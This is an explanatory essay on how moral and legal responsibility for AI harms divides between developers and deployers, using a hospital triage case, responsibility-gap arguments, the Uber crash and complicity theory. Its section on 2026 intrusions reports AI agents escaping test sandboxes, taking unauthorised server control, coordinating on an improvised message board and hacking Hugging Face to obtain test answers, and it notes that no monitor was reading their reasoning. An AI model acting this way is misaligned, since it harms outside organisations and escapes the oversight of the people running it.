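# Dividing moral and legal responsibility for AI harms between developers and deployers

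## Who builds, who deploys and what is being divided

With most artificial intelligence (AI) systems, one company trains a model and another decides to use it, for example to rank patients, screen loan applicants or answer customers. When the system causes harm, courts, regulators and the injured person have to work out how much blame each company deserves, whether the state may punish it and how much it should pay. Lawyers and philosophers faced this problem long before AI, in cases where suppliers, advisers or military commanders contributed to a harm through somebody else's decision.

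The developer is the person or company that builds or trains an AI system and makes it available (the European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider"). The deployer runs the system for a particular purpose and under its own authority. The user is the individual who operates it, and may or may not work for the deployer. Moral and legal responsibility is divided among people and institutions, with no share going to the system itself. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adopt the standard position that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, so they cannot owe damages or deserve blame.

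### From the developer to the patient

Suppose a company trains a general language model, and a medical software firm trains it further on clinical records. A hospital buys the result and decides where in the emergency department to use it. A nurse reads the output, which affects a patient who had no say in any of these decisions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain like this. (The paper uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model and "user" for the organisation that runs the system, which is the deployer in the vocabulary above.) Chains can also branch, and *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a company that makes a tool to check lung X-rays for cancer. The company buys the tool's voice-recognition part from another company, then sells the complete tool to a hospital.

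In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) think "network" is a better word than "chain". Starting from 36 large model providers, they searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents. That count includes investors, chip makers and regulators, so it is a poor guide to how many parties share in any one harm. Their observation that one organisation often holds several roles is more useful for dividing responsibility. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. "Developer" and "deployer" are roles a company has in relation to a particular system, and a company can have both.

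Each party knows something different. Reed and colleagues describe developers as knowing the limits and failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them. Firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically able, yet they customise it for the setting where harm occurs. The organisation that runs the system understands its own use best, but may not know about a weakness that someone upstream has already found, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. Some risks arise only when components from different firms interact, so nobody's tests reveal them. This account fits a general chatbot better than a single-purpose product. A company that sells a triage model knows that hospitals will use it for triage, but not how many nurses they will have, which patients they will treat or how much checking they will do.

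Part of the remedy is for developers and deployers to share information. The US agency NTIA, in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on refinements and actual effects.

How much responsibility a developer should bear for downstream harms also depends on what kind of supplier it resembles. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* records a discussion in Singapore in which participants compared developers to sellers of raw materials, makers of components, and colleges, which train graduates but don't answer for what those graduates later do. The raw-material comparison works if models are near-interchangeable commodities. It gets weaker as the developer makes more of the design choices, and weaker still if only the developer knows the flaws. For example, a triage model that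 its developer has tested on particular groups of patients looks much more like a component than a raw material.

### What the developer can still see and stop

A developer's power over a model after release depends on the form of the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a scale. At one end are models that no outsider can use at all, then come apps and access over the internet, and at the far end are models whose weights anyone can download. (Weights are the numbers that training produces; whoever holds them can run the model.)

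A developer keeps the most control when it provides access to its model over the internet. The model stays on its servers or a partner's, and customers send requests through a programming interface, or API. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a hosting developer can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. A fix reaches every customer at once. But the developer has only a limited view of how the model is used, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer that hosts a triage model may see patient notes come in and rankings go out, but not whether a nurse reads the rankings.

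Keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee that its developer can monitor how it is used or intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. On the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity it considers harmful in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, a monitor records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model. Neither side disputed these facts. The wider case is less settled. The court ruled in August 2026 that the government had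 unlawfully designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another statute, as the trade association CCIA recounts in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

When a developer releases a model's weights for download, it loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its safeguards, connect it to other software and pass it on without telling the developer. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users but not determined ones. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data are harmless, so a deployer may make a model more dangerous without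 meaning to or noticing.

The developer of an open model has control before release, when it decides which data to leave out of training, how hard to test tampered versions, and whether to release in stages. For GLM-5.3, vetted security partners first ran controlled evaluations, then more users got access through an API, and the developer released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open model to do harm.

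Another firm can adapt a model through either kind of access. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats adaptation as joint creation, in which the upstream company supplies the base model and the computing power for fine-tuning, and the downstream firm supplies data and knowledge of its field. If the adapted model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can still switch it off, but its test results may no longer hold because it tested the model before it was adapted. NTIA counts a deployer that fine-tunes a model as a downstream developer, which seems right. A hospital can therefore change roles by fine-tuning a model, without signing any agreement.

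Sometimes the developer is also the deployer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees may use versions that comply with any request, and the system may have permissions that an outside customer's chatbot would not get, such as running code on company servers or launching training runs. The developer then has the most control and faces the least outside scrutiny, because no customer or independent researcher sees what goes wrong.

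A company that can monitor its models may not always do so. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*). OpenAI reportedly took days to recognise that its own agent was behind the attack (Stimson, 2026, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it had no customer to blame, but one can still ask which people inside the company should answer for the attack.

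### Five senses of responsibility

People who argue about who is "responsible" for an AI harm are often answering different questions. Porter and colleagues adapt a list of senses from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and splitting one of their four gives five:

- Causal responsibility: the party's conduct was a cause of the harm. The test they use asks whether the conduct was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Many parties can pass it for one injury, and passing it implies no blame.
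- Role responsibility: the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as an engineer's task of testing a model or a hospital's duty to staff its wards.
- Moral responsibility, or culpability: deserving blame for a wrong, which depends on what the party did, knew and intended.
- Legal liability: a legal duty to pay for the harm or to suffer punishment for it. It usually rests on the breach of a legal duty, but under strict liability a claimant or prosecutor need not prove fault.
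- The forward-looking duty to prevent: what a party ought to do from now on so that the harm does not happen, or does not happen again.

Porter and colleagues place the duty to prevent harm under role responsibility. It is better treated separately, because it can arise simply from what a party knows or can do. An outside researcher who discovers a dangerous fault has no role in the chain, but she still seems to have a duty to tell someone.

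Different parties can be responsible in different senses. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver received a criminal sentence. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they see her as a "liability sink", a person close to the machine who absorbs liability that people further up the chain should have shared. Their complaint is mainly about punishment and blame, since a settlement does transfer money even if it leaves fault unresolved.

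### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually look for four things when assigning blame: contribution, knowledge, control and fault. According to Porter and colleagues, a party that meets the first three conditions can fairly be asked to explain itself, but blame also requires fault.

Asking who contributed to a harm rarely distinguishes the developer from the deployer, because usually both did. When a model's wrong output harms a patient, the harm would not have happened without both the developer's model and the deployer's decision to use it.

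Control is trickier because the word has two meanings. As a condition for blame, it means acting voluntarily and without duress, and both companies nearly always meet that condition, since nobody forced the developer to sell or the deployer to buy. Control can also mean influence over the outcome, which the two companies share. The developer influences how often the model errs, while the deployer decides which cases to use it on and how much humans check its output. At the moment of harm, usually only the deployer can step in, unless the developer hosts the model and happens to be watching. But Brown warns that firms dealing directly with customers, perhaps small ones, may lack the access or skill to fix a fault that came from upstream.

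Developers and deployers differ most in what they know. The developer tends to know the error rates, and the deployer the circumstances in which an error would hurt someone. But a party can be responsible for a harm it didn't know about if it could reasonably have foreseen it. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for a deployer that never opened the manual or a developer that never asked what its customer planned to do. Knowledge is also harder to attribute to a company, because "the developer knew" means that somebody there knew, and the engineer who ran the test may never have spoken to the person who made the sale.

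Fault means falling short of a duty, or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect. Typical examples are thin testing and silence about known defects by developers, and careless choice of use and weak supervision by deployers. The standard has to be achievable. Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting a person to take back control of an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds, which is not feasible. The user is nearest to the harm and so is blamed first, but often has the least knowledge and the least control over the outcome.

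If one company has most of the knowledge about an AI system and another has most of the control over it, it can seem that nobody meets the conditions for blame when the system causes harm, even though somebody should answer for the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### The hospital triage case

In a hypothetical case, a developer licenses a triage model to a hospital, where it ranks arriving patients by how urgently they need care. The developer's own tests showed that, among patients taking a certain drug, the model misses one in fifty cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The developer disclosed this deep in the documentation. The hospital used to have a nurse review every case but cut this to one in ten. A patient on the drug arrives with sepsis. The model misses it, no nurse reviews the case, and the patient suffers an injury that causes a loss of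 $1,000,000.

If the developer's figure is right, the model misses about ten of every 500 sepsis patients on the drug. Under the old rule, a nurse reviewed all ten cases, but under the new one, a nurse reviews only about one of them if the hospital picks cases at random. The model's error rate hasn't changed, but most of the protection against its errors is gone. Because nurses miss sepsis too, the amount of extra harm depends on how many of the ten cases they would have caught.

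That last point matters for causation in an individual case. If a nurse would have spotted the sepsis, the model's miss and the cut in review both caused the injury. If not, the cut was not a cause, however reckless it was. The developer knew the precise defect but perhaps nothing about the staffing. The hospital knew its staffing and had the figure, though it may not have read it. The developer will argue that it disclosed the defect, and the hospital will object to where the disclosure appeared. Each could also have taken an easy precaution. The developer could have moved the warning to the first page, and the hospital could have kept full review for patients on that one drug.

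Now change one fact: the developer hid the test result.

The model misses exactly the same patients, so the causal story looks unchanged. Concealment adds a new cause only if honest disclosure would have led the hospital to act differently, and in the original case the hospital had the figure and cut review anyway. It is unclear whether the hospital weighed the figure or nobody read that far. The roles are also unchanged, although the developer has now plainly failed at one of its tasks, which was arguable before. The developer has the same knowledge in both versions, but here it concealed what it knew, which bears on its fault and so on its culpability.

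The developer's deception also changes the hospital's position, though it is less clear by how much. The hospital could not have foreseen this particular weakness from anything the developer gave it. But it could have foreseen that a triage model would miss some patients, and it still removed nine tenths of the checking. The deception may reduce the hospital's blame, or it may only increase the developer's. Legal liability might differ from moral blame, depending on the doctrine a court applies. The duty to prevent harm shifts most clearly. Before the injury, the hospital could not guard against a defect that nobody had told it about. Afterwards, the developer may be the only party that knows which other hospitals need a warning.

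## Whether divided work leaves harm that nobody answers for

In the triage case at least one company fell short of a duty, but it is harder to say who should answer when neither did. Suppose the developer tests widely and lists every known weakness on the first page, and the hospital has a nurse review every patient. The model keeps learning from the hospital's records, and one winter it starts to rank a rare infection too low. The nurses miss the infection too, and a patient dies. Some philosophers think that cases like this leave a responsibility gap and that learning machines will make such cases common.

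### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, and in doing so hands control to the operator. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the owner answers for it. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer does, because no owner expects a candle to explode. Once a machine can learn, its manufacturer can no longer write an accurate manual. The argument then runs as follows:

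1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control some of its actions.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for those actions.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
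5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he or she misses a meeting, which costs the firm a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since installation. Matthias says better engineering would not remove the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

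A model whose weights stay fixed after release fits the second premise less well, since it doesn't change while in use on the ward. But its developer still can't predict its output for every input. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that opacity and complexity can give people the same excuse even if the system never learns in use.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines a weapon that decides, without orders to do so, to bomb enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and clears each of them:

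- The programmer may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people, in which case those who used it anyway accepted the risk. And the more autonomous the weapon, the less its choices reflect the programmer's. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commander sent the weapon out, much as an officer fires artillery that may miss. But if the weapon picks its own targets, the commander's orders do not settle whom it attacks, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame an officer for choices the officer could not control.
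- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it. Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which the machine lacks.

He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting a war justly requires that somebody can answer for the deaths. The programmer's warning does little to support this conclusion. A warning moves responsibility to the people who ignore it, as the developer in the triage case would argue, so only the weapon's unpredictability could clear both the programmer and the commander.

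### People answer for the risks they run

A person who cannot predict a particular act may still know that acts of that kind are likely. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite, but does control whether it gets loose. Similarly, a developer controls whether to release a model, and a deployer controls where to use it. If either decision was reckless, it can justify blaming whoever made it for what the model does. This is probably the strongest reply to Matthias, who concedes part of it in a footnote, where he says that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls that a different point, but it seems closer to the main one, since an injured person usually complains about the decision to sell.

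The reply only assigns blame where somebody was wrong to run the risk. The careful developer and hospital at the start of this section may have run a small, well-understood risk because the model saved many more patients than it harmed. In that case nobody is at fault, but that doesn't mean there is a gap. Matthias himself accepts that when a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible for the accident and society bears the loss. A death leaves a gap only if somebody *ought* to answer for it, and people disagree about when somebody should. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue against Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that what matters is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. Their approach is plausible for hospitals too. A patient harmed by a beneficial system that was carefully developed and used may have a strong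 claim to compensation but nobody to blame.

Even when somebody answers for a harm, the blame they bear can seem far too small. People usually deserve less blame for carelessly running a risk than for causing the same harm on purpose. When a machine does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, the humans behind it may be guilty only of carelessness.

Matthias makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is by treating moral and legal responsibility together. A legislature can impose strict liability on a developer that had no control over a particular output, and the victim is then compensated. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that lawyers who consider only liability overlook whether any human is still morally responsible for the system.

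### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has fixed on blame and missed other ways in which people fail to answer for AI. They distinguish four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, AI makes events so hard to predict and control that everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, as in an avoidable road crash that no individual could have foreseen or prevented.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor who relies on an opaque model may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
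- In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, often because the real discretion has moved to data analysts at a private contractor.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. Engineers who consider only the technical benefits are an example.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A hospital might narrow the second gap by choosing a model whose outputs its doctors can explain, but an explanation doesn't compensate anyone and may show that nobody was at fault. A government could address the third by writing audit rights into its contracts. The fourth requires training people and giving somebody the authority to stop a project. The culpability gap is the hardest to close, because no reform can make a person blameworthy for an event they could not have foreseen. Santoni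 de Sio and Mecacci therefore want designers to arrange people and machines in advance so that the whole system stays under "meaningful human control". They mean that the system should match the reasons and capacities of the humans involved, which is more a design goal than a test a court could apply.

### Too many contributors

Bureaucracies and companies made it unclear who was to blame long before computers could learn. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson's cases have many contributors, each with a small part and a partial view, whereas in Matthias's cases no human seems to have contributed in a way that merits blame.

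AI increases the number of people and organisations that can contribute to a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car whose crash might involve its driver, its manufacturer, two software suppliers and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The car may also have learned from the behaviour of thousands of other drivers.

Thompson would judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted otherwise. It is no excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. He rejected two easier answers. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little that person may have known, and blaming the whole organisation lets individuals off while unfairly implicating those who objected. Applying his approach to AI requires good records of who ran which test, who saw the result and who approved the release,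 more than it requires a new theory. Sometimes, however, the records will show no individual error because each person reasonably relied on the next. The person to question then is whoever organised the work so that nobody checked the whole.

### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

Several people can each be fully responsible for one outcome, because being fully responsible doesn't mean being solely responsible. In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), Michael Zimmerman argued against the natural view that sharing dilutes blame, so that two equal wrongdoers each deserve half of what one would deserve alone. On that view, a company could reduce every engineer's blame for a dangerous release by having more people sign off on it.

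Suppose the triage developer hides its sepsis result, and the hospital, having found the same weakness in its own audits, cuts nurse review anyway. Each knew enough to prevent the injury and chose not to. The hospital's choice is no reason to blame the developer less. One party's conduct can still reduce another's blame if it changes what the other could reasonably believe. A developer that had good reason to expect full nurse review is less to blame than one that knew about the cut. The reduction depends on what the developer knew, so it would be the same whether one hospital or five had misled it.

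Derek Parfit attacked a related idea, the "share of the total" view, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own while a fifth person takes your place. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share, joining the four counts as saving 25 lives, which is more than the ten you could save alone. But 110 people survive if you go elsewhere and only 100 if you join, so counting shares gives the wrong answer about what to do.

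Parfit was writing about benefits and harms, so his example doesn't by itself settle how much blame anyone deserves. It does undermine the idea that each contributor accounts for a separate share of the outcome. He also saw that it would be a mistake to ask only what difference one person made. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot would have killed, neither shooter made a difference, yet both acted wrongly because together they killed. A developer and a deployer should not escape blame merely because either one's failure alone would have caused the harm.

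Damages, however, are limited by the loss, which for the triage patient was $1,000,000. If a court finds the two companies equally at fault, each may bear $500,000. If each paid the full $1,000,000, the patient would receive twice the loss. The shares have to add up to 100 percent because they divide one sum of money. Blame depends on each party's own conduct and has no such total. Punishment can work the same way as blame, since a court can give each of two murderers a full sentence for one killing.

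Suppose a third company, which installed the software, turns out to be just as careless. With equal shares, each bears about $333,333. The hospital's share has fallen by a third although its conduct has not changed, so the new percentage does not measure how much blame the hospital deserves.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her idea is close to the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues saw in Uber's safety driver, but she stresses how little control the operator had and how the reputations of the technology and the company behind it stay intact. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that people who can't find a proper target for blame will look for a scapegoat.

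That crash, in Tempe, Arizona, is the usual example for self-driving cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's driving software hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms.

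Uber had removed two other protections. It disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In most of the simulations Volvo later ran, that braking system avoided the collision. Some months before the crash, Uber also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, spent much of the trip looking down while a television programme streamed on her phone. She said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

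In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Vasquez was at fault, because she had a brake and a steering wheel, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had removed both the colleague and the braking system that could have compensated for this. Her fault does not reduce Uber's. The prosecutor's decision doesn't show that the company was morally blameless either, because a company can deserve blame for conduct that does not support a criminal charge.

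### The 2026 intrusions

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) had broken into outside organisations' computers. These look like ideal examples for Matthias's argument, since nobody ordered the intrusions. The largest was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI was both developer and deployer.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. To measure the most its models could do, the company had switched off the filters that block hacking in its products. The agents escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700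 joined the attack. It also reports that no human directed the attack, although humans had built the environment, granted access and set the tasks.

OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended", and nothing public suggests otherwise. If responsibility required control over each act, the argument for a gap would succeed here. But OpenAI's later technical report contains a record of what its staff had seen beforehand:

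| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a software package server as a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity, but the tests went on |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server and scanned the internal network | Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
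| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the unauthorised administrator access, took the server offline and patched the weaknesses they knew of |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Escaped through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July |

Although nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the particular flaw, staff knew by 7 July that agents taking this test had seized control of a server they were only supposed to download from. Restarting the tests after that was a fairly clear case of knowingly running a risk. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

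The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, goes further and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. The state also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI describes an internal alert on 19 July that led it to contact Hugging Face the next day.

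OpenAI's best defence is that it had to test without filters to find out how dangerous the models were. That justifies removing the filters, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching closely. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the test, and that by OpenAI's account its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. A company can monitor a model without preventing it from showing what it can do. The fault therefore seems to lie more in how OpenAI contained and supervised the test than in its decision to run it.

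Inside OpenAI this is a problem of many hands. One team saw the activity in May, on-call staff handled the alert in June, and incident responders found the compromised server in July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. The on-call staff who let the run continue are obvious candidates for a moral crumple zone, because their advice is on record and they may not have known about May. Thompson's questions point instead to whoever should have made sure the warnings reached someone with the power to halt the tests. OpenAI has since told responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes, which gives them a definite duty to act.

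Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three intrusions in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environment, had left it connected. One model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it without either company noticing at the time.

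There is less evidence here that anyone knowingly ran the risk, although Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs could have helped. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic thereby took on a duty to prevent further harm, but by saying "as if" it left open who was to blame for the harm already done.

Anthropic later reported a fourth incident and corrected its explanation. It had first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed everything was a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and it called some of their behaviour reckless. That description does not shift blame to the models. If anything, the finding weakens the company's excuse. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behaviour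 in earlier models, so it had some reason to doubt that an instruction about internet access would restrain a model. However, its testing had not revealed behaviour this serious.

Two parties are also involved when another organisation runs the test. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested models from both companies with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' hacking filters off. Lemieux and Abouzeid count 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. The institute chose those conditions, and the developers had trained the models that misbehaved under them.

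The gap is most real in criminal law. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors using the main US hacking statute must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit told Johnson that he would not look to the statute as it stands. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in accounts of the attack, the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. His substitution shows the difference between what a human hacker would be guilty of and what a careless company is guilty of. That difference may shrink as such incidents recur. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, argued that only the first company to suffer one could plead ignorance. Even so, a company can know that agents sometimes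 break into systems without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one.

Civil law has more room to hold someone responsible. In September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, citing a California statute that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that the group wants a court order and no damages, and that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that at the Senate hearing, where Senator Josh Hawley was promoting his own liability bill, Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

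In each of these incidents the victims could at least identify an organisation that had run the agents. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody left to sue. They suggest letting courts seize such an agent's funds, as maritime law lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. That would compensate the victim for as long as the money lasted, but it would leave nobody to blame, except perhaps the dead owner who set the agent running with no way to stop it.

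## Complicity: when a builder shares in a wrong that a deployer commits

Nobody wanted the harm in the triage case or the 2026 intrusions, but a deployer can also use an AI system to do wrong on purpose. Suppose a police ministry runs a language model over private messages to find the people who organised a peaceful protest, and then jails them. The ministry is the principal wrongdoer because it commits the wrong itself. The company that built the model may be complicit, which means sharing in the guilt of someone else's wrong by helping or encouraging it.

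An accomplice is responsible for something it did, whereas vicarious responsibility requires only a relationship. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it.

### How a helper comes to share in a wrong

The legal scholar Sanford Kadish argued in 1985 that one person does not cause another's free choice in the way that a spark causes a fire. As Bazargan-Forward (2017) explains in *Complicity*, Kadish distinguished causes, which make their effects happen, from influences, which only make a choice more likely and can always be ignored. On this view the developer influenced the ministry but did not cause the jailings, so any guilt the developer has must derive from the ministry's wrong. Kadish (1997) wrote in *Reckless Complicity* that helpers who intend to help connect themselves to the wrongdoer by choosing to take part. A seller who merely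 runs the risk that a customer will do wrong has not made that choice.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, saw no reason to exempt human choices from causation. Someone who pays a hitman causes the victim's death, but the hitman is no less responsible and is still the only killer. Principals and accomplices both change what happens, but accomplices do it through principals. Gardner's account also covers help that proves unnecessary. A burglar who borrows tools might have got in without them, but the lender still contributed to the burglary that took place. Help that has no effect is only attempted help. If the ministry bought the model but never ran it, the developer would not be complicit in the jailings, though selling it might still have been wrong.

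Kutz (2000) argues in *Complicitous Accountability* that a person can be complicit without making any difference. His example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the firestorm would have happened even if any one of them had stayed at home. Kutz holds each of them accountable because each intended to do his part in a collective act. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes his book's principle that someone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make".

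Dresden is a weaker example than it looks, because every crew that dropped bombs presumably started some of the fires, and an act can be one of the causes of an outcome that would have occurred anyway. Bazargan-Forward has a clearer case, in which hundreds of criminals donate to a fund for hiring an assassin and the fund collects far more than the assassin's fee. One donor's money is never spent, but that donor still seems to share in the murder. Kutz can explain why more easily than Gardner can.

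The two theories suit different developers. If the ministry hires three contractors to build the same matching tool and uses only one of the results, the other two have still joined its project, which on Kutz's account is enough to make them complicit. Kutz also considers people who fail or refuse to see how their work contributes to a collective harm. An AI example would be an engineer who tunes one component and never asks what it is for. But a company that sells a general model to anyone with a credit card hasn't joined any customer's project, because it intends only to sell access. For that company, it is more useful to ask, as Gardner does, whether the ministry committed its wrong with the company's help.

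### A formula for degrees of complicity

Some helpers are much more to blame than others. Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed a way to grade them in *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013). In words, they make blameworthiness for an act of complicity a function of four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the formula in symbols:

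CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the helper's blameworthiness, and the factors are these:

- **Responsibility (RF)** depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that it was contributing, and knew that what it contributed to was wrong. It is enough that the helper could and should have found these things out. If any of the three is missing, RF is zero and so is the blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame for it.
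- **Badness (BF)** is the badness of the wrong itself, however much or little the principal deserves blame for it. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. By the same reasoning, a developer can deserve more blame than the deployer it helps.
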